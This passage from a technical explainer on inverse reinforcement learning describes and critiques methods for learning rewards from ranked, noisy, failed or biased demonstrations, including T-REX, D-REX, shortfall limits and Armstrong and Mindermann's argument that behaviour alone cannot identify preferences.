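A ranking helps by reducing e. Brown and colleagues calculate that if each comparison rules out a random half of the possible weights, seven comparisons rule out 99 percent of them. Real comparisons are often less informative. In the driving example, adding a drive at (0.35, 0.25) and ranking it between the first two gives the learner no new information, because it differs from them in the same direction as they differ from each other.

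Rankings can also reveal differences that an optimal expert's behaviour doesn't show. In the three-state world, watching an expert go to B never shows whether A is better than C, but a judge can show that A is better by ranking someone who goes to A above someone who goes to C. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) made this point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, which a conference had rejected in 2011. Their method looks for weights that separate the ranks by the widest margins. On a grid where even rows were worth more than odd ones but the optimal policy didn't show it, their learned policies performed at least 20 percent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's method. Ordinary records can sometimes supply the ranking. They used a year of location data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou to rank the drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger.

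### How far T-REX gets beyond its demonstrations

Brown and colleagues trained programs to move simulated robots, saved them at intervals during training and recorded a run from each saved version. They ranked the runs by the true reward and gave T-REX only the worst ones. The table shows the distance each robot travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
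|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX learned a faster crawl from HalfCheetah demonstrations that mostly showed crawling. It learned to run well only from better demonstrations. With Ant, the learned reward tracked the true one poorly, and T-REX performed far worse than the best of the 40 demonstrations. The learner also received the benchmark's penalty for effort, which is part of the true reward, but that penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

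On Atari games, T-REX was given twelve ranked demonstrations per game but not the game score. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. In Q*bert the score rose from 800 to over 32,000 because T-REX repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward predicted Q*bert scores badly, so that result is weak evidence that T-REX had inferred the game's actual reward. The published scores are also the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance.

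Those demonstrations came from programs. When T-REX was trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by their game scores, it beat the best novice in three games out of five. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600 points. In Ms Pacman, it scored less than half as much as the best novice. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims, as Hero does.

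A ranking based on the true score is better than most judges could provide. Brown and colleagues therefore swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the Hopper ranking, and found that T-REX still worked well when up to about 15 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The majority judgements were right for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, the game with the least accurate judgements, it scored almost nothing. In another test, they ranked the robot runs by when the program had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking, which suggests that a recording of someone practising could replace the judge.

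### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced alongside their condition, makes its own ranking:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels, replacing its action with a random one in a fraction ε of steps.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX and train a policy on it.

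The extra information is an assumption that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that more noise always makes the clone perform worse. Brown and colleagues support the claim about noise with a calculation. If the clone takes the best action in a fraction b of steps and there are many possible actions, adding noise ε makes it take a wrong action in a fraction 1 − b(1 − ε) of steps. With b = 0.6, wrong actions rise from 40 percent without noise to 70 percent at ε = 0.5. The calculation treats every state alike and counts wrong actions instead of lost reward.

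The assumption fails on the toy road for the driver who never pulls out. That driver's policy is worth 1.83 on a clear right lane, but choosing lanes at random is worth 5.62 because it sometimes avoids a slow car. Collisions become rarer as the noise increases, so they count as a sign of good driving in the ranking. The method's stated condition excludes this case, but a designer who doesn't know the reward may not notice.

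The assumption mostly held in the experiments. The clones' performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, and D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight tasks out of nine. On HalfCheetah, its return was 973, against 188 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average, although the best demonstration had won by 14. On Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX. The demonstrators were partly trained programs that had already improved on random behaviour by learning from the true reward, so their remaining mistakes may be easier to correct than a person's.

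A ranking shows that one noise level is better than another, but not by how much. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) introduced SSRR, which models how performance declines as noise increases and fits the reward to that relationship. SSRR also uses a version of adversarial IRL adapted to noisy runs, because noise takes the policy to states that the demonstrations don't cover. The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.75 for earlier work, and the resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by about 200 percent. A table tennis robot trained this way did significantly better than its human demonstrator.

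Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, identify two weaknesses of using random noise to degrade runs. The damage depends on whether the noise occurs at a critical moment, and random errors represent only some of the ways to do a task badly. They degraded the runs systematically instead, and obtained rewards that matched the true one at least as well as SSRR's did. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that T-REX and D-REX train a policy on a fixed reward, so the policy can reach states where that reward has not been tested.

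### Labelled failures

Labelling demonstrations as successes or failures ranks them in two grades. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended maximum entropy IRL to use such labels. As Brown and colleagues describe the method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner matches the feature expectations of the successful demonstrations and avoids matching those of the failed ones.

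Suppose a successful drive has feature values of (0.5, 0.2) for speed and crashes, and a failed one has (0.5, 0.6). The speeds are equal, so the failure label is evidence that crashes lower the reward. If the failed drive had also been slower, the label wouldn't show which feature was responsible. Failures can therefore narrow the set of possible rewards, but a learner that matches the successful drives exactly still gets only as much reward as they did.

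Grollman and Billard's earlier method (2011) learns from failed attempts alone, when nobody has managed the task. According to Brown and colleagues, the method requires a person to first sort the attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. This sorting indicates which direction to improve in, which a failure label alone does not.

Labels also leave out how bad a failure was. On the toy road, labelling the driver who never pulls out as a failure doesn't help to choose between a collision reward of −10 and one of −1,000.

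### Limits on how bad a demonstrator is

A limit on a poor demonstrator's shortfall can help with that choice. Poiani and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), combine an optimal expert with worse ones to reduce the ambiguity of the reward. Suppose the other rewards on the toy road are known, and someone states that the driver who never pulls out does at most 8 worse than the expert. That driver exchanges 0.743 discounted visits to the left lane for collisions, so

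0.743 × (0.5 − R(collision)) ≤ 8

and the collision reward can't be below about −10.3. In light rain, where the driver should use the right lane if the collision reward is above −55, this settles the plan. Any limit up to about 41 would do. The worse driver supplies the missing lower limit because that driver has collisions and the expert doesn't.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, removes the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a number ε_k, the most that demonstrator can fall short of the best possible return. The learner keeps a reward r only if

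(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ ε_k

for every k. Each demonstrator defines a feasible reward set, and the learner keeps the intersection. A linear program can search this set, as in Ng and Russell's method. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and occupancy measures also sum to 1, so every return lies between 0 and 1.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new demonstrator spends a fraction α of the time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before, and the limit on the new demonstrator's loss is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if 100 pairs have been visited and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.002. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of 0.01 for each visited pair and zero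 for the others, but the new one loses 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so a limit below 0.002 excludes this reward.

Two theorems concern how close the remaining rewards come to the right answer. The measure, which Kim and colleagues call the gap, is the largest suboptimality that the truly optimal policy has under any remaining reward. Both theorems assume that the limits are correct, in the sense that they don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally:

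gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

Here d is the mixture's occupancy measure, d* is the optimal policy's, ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences, and ε is the average limit, weighted as in the mixture. Under any remaining reward, the mixture falls at most ε short of the best return. No reward exceeds 1, so the optimal policy's return differs from the mixture's by at most ‖d − d*‖₁. If that distance is 0.1 and the average limit is 0.05, the optimal policy falls at most 0.15 short of the best return under any remaining reward.

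The second theorem is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover the task between them. Take any wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy falls more than δ short. The theorem requires another reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator k with two properties:

- Under r′, demonstrator k falls short by almost the full limit, somewhere between ε_k − δ and ε_k.
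- The optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

Under r̃, demonstrator k's shortfall equals the optimal policy's shortfall plus its lead over k. The optimal policy's shortfall is more than δ and its lead over k is more than ε_k − δ, so k's shortfall is more than ε_k. That exceeds the limit, so the learner discards r̃. If such a pair exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ.

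This requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a reward is positive only for an action the optimal policy never takes, and zero otherwise. The optimal policy earns nothing under this reward, so it can't outperform any demonstrator, whereas under r′ it never does worse than the demonstrator. The second property therefore fails for every demonstrator. The theorem can apply only if δ is at least as large as the most any policy could earn from such a reward, which is often a large part of the whole scale.

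### Where other methods stay wrong

The intersection has a clear advantage over likelihood methods when bad demonstrators outnumber good ones. Kim and colleagues built datasets to mislead maximum entropy IRL, using a choice between two actions. With numbers chosen for illustration, one demonstrator takes the better action 90 percent of the time and has a limit of 0.1, while nine others always take the worse action and have a limit of 1. Maximum entropy IRL with β = 10 for the first and β = 1 for the rest infers that the worse action is better. The first demonstrator's limit excludes any reward that puts the worse action more than 0.11 ahead, however many bad demonstrators are added.

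Their example against ranking has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middling one, and one always takes the worst. The ranking method is given three comparisons, each placing one of the other demonstrators above the worst. It gives all the reward to the middling action, because two comparisons favour that action and only one favours the best. But the example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. If both are added, the same loss gives all the reward to the best action. The failure therefore comes from the incomplete ranking. Even a full ranking, though, can't express that two demonstrators are equally good at different things.

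Even a correct intersection includes useless rewards, such as a constant reward, which satisfies every limit. From the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximizes the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy known to be bad. Suppose a trip has two junctions, and the correct turn at each is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Driver A knows only the first junction and driver B only the second, so each falls 1 short of the best possible trip. The pooled record shows the correct turn half the time at both junctions, so maximum entropy IRL finds no preference. Limiting each driver's shortfall to 1 allows the correct turn to be worth anywhere from 1 less to 1 more than the wrong one. If the baseline takes the wrong turn at both junctions, the drivers' average lead is largest when each correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and a learner using that reward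 outperforms both drivers. A baseline that turns at random would not help, because the average driver does no better than it under any reward.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 by 20 grids with 20 shortcut portals. The demonstrator used the portals it knew and otherwise took the best walking route. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower values are better.

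| What the demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Intersected sets | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th knows k portals | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the first case, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. The second case is more impressive, because no demonstrator knows more than one portal in twenty. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improves in this case, since 19 out of 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal.

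Kim and colleagues attribute the second result to their second theorem, but the theorem can't explain a value as low as 0.043. A policy that walks to a central square and keeps trying to enter a portal that isn't there would earn about 0.6 from a reward for that action alone, so δ can't be smaller than that. The low limits and the choice of baseline are more likely explanations. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, so the measure can show that the inferred reward doesn't contradict the optimal policy, but not that a learner trained on the reward would find that policy.

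The second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic questions that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model then scored a correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name. It scored the correct answer higher in 63.7 percent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with five. The average win rate was 70.2 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for maximum entropy IRL, which did worse than guessing.

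This comparison favours the new method, whose baseline was the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown", exactly the mistake the demonstrators made. The baseline therefore identified their errors, information that maximum entropy IRL didn't have. The test also only scored prepared answers, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on the reward would write better ones.

In both tests, the demonstrators were programs that behaved perfectly within their speciality and failed in a fixed way outside it. People's knowledge rarely divides so neatly. The limits were also artificial, since Kim and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one that knew a single portal and the one that knew all twenty. The good results suggest that the method can work without individually measured limits, but they don't show how it performs when someone misjudges a real person's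 shortfall.

To state a limit, the designer must know roughly how well the best possible policy would do, which is hard to judge in a task that nobody has mastered. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires some other measure of performance, which the designer often lacks.

A loose limit only leaves more rewards in the set, but a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. On the toy road, the driver who never pulls out falls 7.80 short of the expert. With a limit of 4, the learner infers that the collision reward is no lower than −4.9, when it is −10. In heavy rain, the right lane is then best under every remaining reward, so the learner drives there and earns 3.39 instead of the 5.50 it would have earned by keeping left.

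## Demonstrators with systematic errors and false beliefs

Suppose a person values lunch at café A at 10, lunch at café B at 6, and finding a café closed at 0. The person thinks A is 80 percent likely to be open, so going there has an expected value of 8, and they choose A. It turns out to be closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this infers that they prefer a closed café to lunch at B, and therefore value lunch at B below 0.

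Watching for longer doesn't correct the observer's mistake, although it might if the person had simply slipped. Suppose the person chooses in the noisily rational way described earlier, with β = 1, and learns whether A is open only on arrival. Given the gap between 8 and 6, the person goes to A on 88 percent of days, whether or not it is open. From closed days, the observer infers that B is worth 2 less than a locked door, and from open days, that it is worth 2 less than lunch at A. Values of 0 for A and −2 for B fit the whole record perfectly, and each further day makes the observer more confident in them. An assistant that relied on these values would send the person to A even when it knew A was closed.

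The choices depend only on the value of A multiplied by the person's probability that A is open, minus the value of B. Many combinations of that probability and the two values give 2.

| Belief that A is open | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the truth) | 10 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 0% | 10 | −2 |

### Any reward fits some way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this problem is general. Observing a fully rational expert in enough environments can remove most of the ambiguity about the reward, but they showed that this remedy can fail when the learner doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. Their argument has five steps:

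1. A person's policy π is the joint product of a reward R and a planner p, so that π = p(R). The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and false belief.
2. The most that observation can reveal is the whole policy. A learner that can already predict every action has nothing more to learn from watching.
3. For any reward, some planner produces exactly that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.
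4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
5. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, and the proof of the third takes two lines. The fifth is the paper's main contribution, because when several theories fit the same data, people usually choose the simplest. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's examples to a person who always walks to café A.

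| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best café, believing A is 80% likely to be open | A 10, B 6, closed 0 |
| Always walks to A, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for walking to A, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for walking to A, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the worst café, with the same belief as in the first row | A −10, B −6, closed 0 |

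All five rows predict the same behaviour, but they would lead an assistant to act very differently. Under the second, nothing the assistant does matters. Under the third, the person never makes a mistake, so there is nothing to help with. Under the last, the assistant should try to keep the person out of both cafés. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with physics, where the choice between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference.

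### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, one short instruction recovers the policy by running the planner on the reward. A little more code, such as "reward 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other", turns the policy into the pair in the second, third or fourth row of the table. Each of these degenerate pairs is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

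Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the right pair could be the shortest. The proof therefore covers only languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

The argument also depends on the realistic pair being much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the size of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people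 disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even someone who knew a person's entire policy would have to decide many such questions before separating the person's errors from their preferences.

If the conjecture is wrong, the realistic pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity would give it some weight. But the last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so a person's reward and its exact opposite have similar complexity. Even a small difference in length could matter, since under the usual simplicity prior a program ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable, but the proof doesn't show which of the two programs would be shorter.

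Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper's term for these is "normative assumptions". One example is that people usually prefer eating lunch to standing outside a locked café.

An observer might also find evidence of a person's motives by looking inside their decision process. In an example from the paper, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. An observer could distinguish these motives by checking whether the program behind her decision calls when the cards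 favour her or when Bob's manner suggests that he will win. This works only if the observer can tell which part of the program, or of Alice's brain, represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied a learner with unlimited data that assumes the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour by one rule, f, when the demonstrator follows another, g. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and returns some reward R for which f(R) equals that policy. Skalse and Abate asked when R is sure to have the same optimal policies as R*, or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

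| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Optimal policies are right if | Ranking of all policies is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly right | no guarantee |
| Action-based, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ*) | the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition is known | only the weight on entropy is wrong |

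The action-based model tolerates the most error, because it can identify the best option as long as the demonstrator chooses it most often. If a driver takes the best of three routes on half of all days, the worst on 30 percent and the middle one on 20 percent, the learner identifies the best route. It also ranks the worst route above the middle one, but this matters only if the best route closes. The café example violates even this model's condition, because on closed days the person usually makes the worse choice.

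Two standard models can also conflict. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway and a road that forks into three routes, each worth 0.5 more than the motorway. A driver who follows the action-based model with β = 1 takes the forking road 62 percent of the time. Maximum causal entropy gives that road a higher probability just because it offers three routes. A learner that assumes this model can therefore fit the 62 percent only by inferring that each of the three routes is worth 0.6 less than the motorway, which reverses the driver's preference.

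### Small errors that can matter a great deal

Skalse and Abate also found that almost no model guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that even nearly correct values do not guarantee a nearly correct reward, though Skalse and Abate had presumed otherwise two years earlier.

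They measured the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

If Φ(A) is 100 instead of 5 in the three-state world, the shaping rewards are 90 for moving from B to A and −10 for every later step there. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards cancel exactly, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the true reward includes them. If the correct factor is 0.91, they lower the value of moving to A and staying there by 11.1. With a Φ(A) of 1,000, they lower it by 111. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can be unsafe.

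A wrong transition probability has a similar effect. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, the first with a reward of 100 and the second with a reward of −100. The expected reward is zero if the two states are equally likely, but 2 if the first state's actual probability is 51 percent.

These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to count as unreliable. The button-presser in the same three-state world is a much milder example if the reward depends only on the state. The inferred difference between A and C is 1.22 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.21 with 0.91. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the designer must be sure the true reward satisfies the restriction.

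Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging by this measure. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.01 between two options, a person picks the better one 50.25 percent of the time. If the record shows 49.75 percent, the learner infers the opposite preference. Acting on that mistake leaves the person only 0.01 worse off, so the distance exaggerates the harm. But if the person is very careless, with a β of 0.001, the same percentages imply a gap of 10. An incorrect β doesn't change the inferred ranking, but it can make the learner underestimate how much worse one option is.

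### Building biases into the model

One response is to model known human biases explicitly. Standard IRL discounts future rewards exponentially, by γ^t, but many psychological studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30, while going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

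When someone pays for a membership and doesn't use it, a learner that assumes exponential discounting infers that buying has a reward of at least 0, as if the person liked owning an unused membership. A learner that models the person correctly, and knows the price, the value of k and that the person expected to exercise, can infer much more. The plan could be attractive at first and unattractive later only if the benefits were worth more than 12, so the failed plan is evidence that the person cares about them.

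According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses Bayesian inference to identify a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. The paper also shows that a learner that assumes only random errors can fail when people repeat the same mistake.

In the café example, suppose the learner thinks A and B are worth either 10 and 6 or 6 and 10, and that the person either knows A is closed or thinks it is 80 percent likely to be open. If all four combinations are equally probable at first, one walk to the closed café raises the probability of the correct combination to 99 percent. But this happens only because the learner never considers that B might be worth −2. If B were worth −2 and the person knew A was closed, the walk would be exactly as likely as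 it is under the correct combination, so further walks would not change the odds between the two explanations.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with many models of bias from psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the 2021 study confirmed that the wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour does, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly. The gym membership fits this finding, because a consistent person who stayed at home from the start would show only that the whole plan was not worthwhile.

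Knowing a demonstrator's bias isn't always enough to infer their reward. The paper on non-exponential discounting proves that, in general, IRL can't learn enough about the reward of someone who discounts this way to identify the optimal policy. What counts as optimal is also disputable, because the same person wants different things when buying a gym membership and when at the gym. Deciding which of these preferences an assistant should serve requires a normative assumption.

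### Learning biases from data

Shah and co-authors (2019) tried to learn demonstrators' biases instead of specifying them. They learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and co-authors concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that can make such learning possible, both used in an anonymous 2019 conference submission that they called a promising first try. The first is that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational. The program starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts its many parameters to fit the behaviour. The second is that the reward is already known in some examples, so the program can learn the planner from them by supervised learning. For instance, a designer could offer people cash prizes, learn a planner from their choices, and use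 it to interpret choices whose rewards are unknown. This works only if people make the same mistakes in both settings and want the prizes.

### Inferring beliefs together with rewards

A false belief can be easier to model than a general bias, because someone who acts on it may otherwise be perfectly rational. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of a task, which may be wrong. Their method looks for the rewards, the transitions and the sensory noise that the animal assumes:

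1. Train a neural network to act well for any setting of these quantities, using many settings drawn at random.
2. For a candidate setting, estimate what the animal observed and what it therefore believed at each moment.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are under those beliefs.
4. Adjust the setting to make the actions more probable, and repeat from step 2.

They tested the method on a virtual task in which an agent steers towards a "firefly" that is visible only briefly. The agent has only a noisy sense of its own movement and earns a reward if it stops close enough to the firefly. The method recovered the simulated agents' assumptions about as accurately as the limited data allowed.

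The task can separate beliefs from rewards because the distance to the target varies. An agent that overestimates its speed by 10 percent would stop about 9 percent short of every target, whereas one that dislikes effort would reach near targets and give up on far ones. Daptardar and colleagues point out that inferring both the rewards and the dynamics the agent assumes is impossible in general unless something constrains the model. They assume that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about its parameter values. The simulated agents satisfied this assumption by design, but a real animal may not, and a good fit would not prove that it did.

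A person may also be unaware of some options. If they don't know about a third café, a learner that assumes they considered and rejected it will infer that it is worse than the other two. Skalse and Abate report that a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such errors can be catastrophic.

Economists face the same difficulty. As Rawat and Rust explain in their 2026 review, both IRL and dynamic discrete choice assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Suppose car buyers expect to spend 1,000 a year on fuel but actually spend 1,500. An economist who assumes they know the true figure will infer that they care about each unit of fuel spending only two thirds as much as they really do. The model may still correctly predict how many cars people buy after a change in fuel tax, as long as they keep underestimating the cost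 by a third. But it will underestimate by a third how much fuel costs reduce their welfare, and estimating such effects is one of the main reasons for inferring preferences.

### Evidence that separates beliefs from rewards

Changing the environment helps only if it also changes what the person believes. If café A began to close more often without the person noticing, their choices would stay the same and the observer would learn nothing. Telling the person whether A is open is much more informative.

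| What the person hears | Days at A | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | belief × A − B = 2 |
| A is open | 98.2% | A − B = 4 |
| A is closed | 0.25% | B = 6 |

The last two rows give values of 10 for A and 6 for B. With those values, the first row gives a belief of 80 percent. In practice, the last row would take years to measure, because the person would go to the closed café only about once in 400 days.

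Asking the person how likely A is to be open could replace that row. A stated belief of 80 percent, together with the first two rows, also gives values of 10 and 6. The stated belief isn't enough on its own, because values of 5 and 2 fit the ordinary days equally well. It could also mislead if people don't act on the probabilities they report.

These calculations still assume that the person believes what they hear and tries to get the better lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about Alice. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would show an observer whether she wanted his money or his affection, but only if the observer already assumed a great deal about how people pursue what they want. A person who values the cafés at −10 and −6 and always tries to pick the worse option would produce all three rows of the table.
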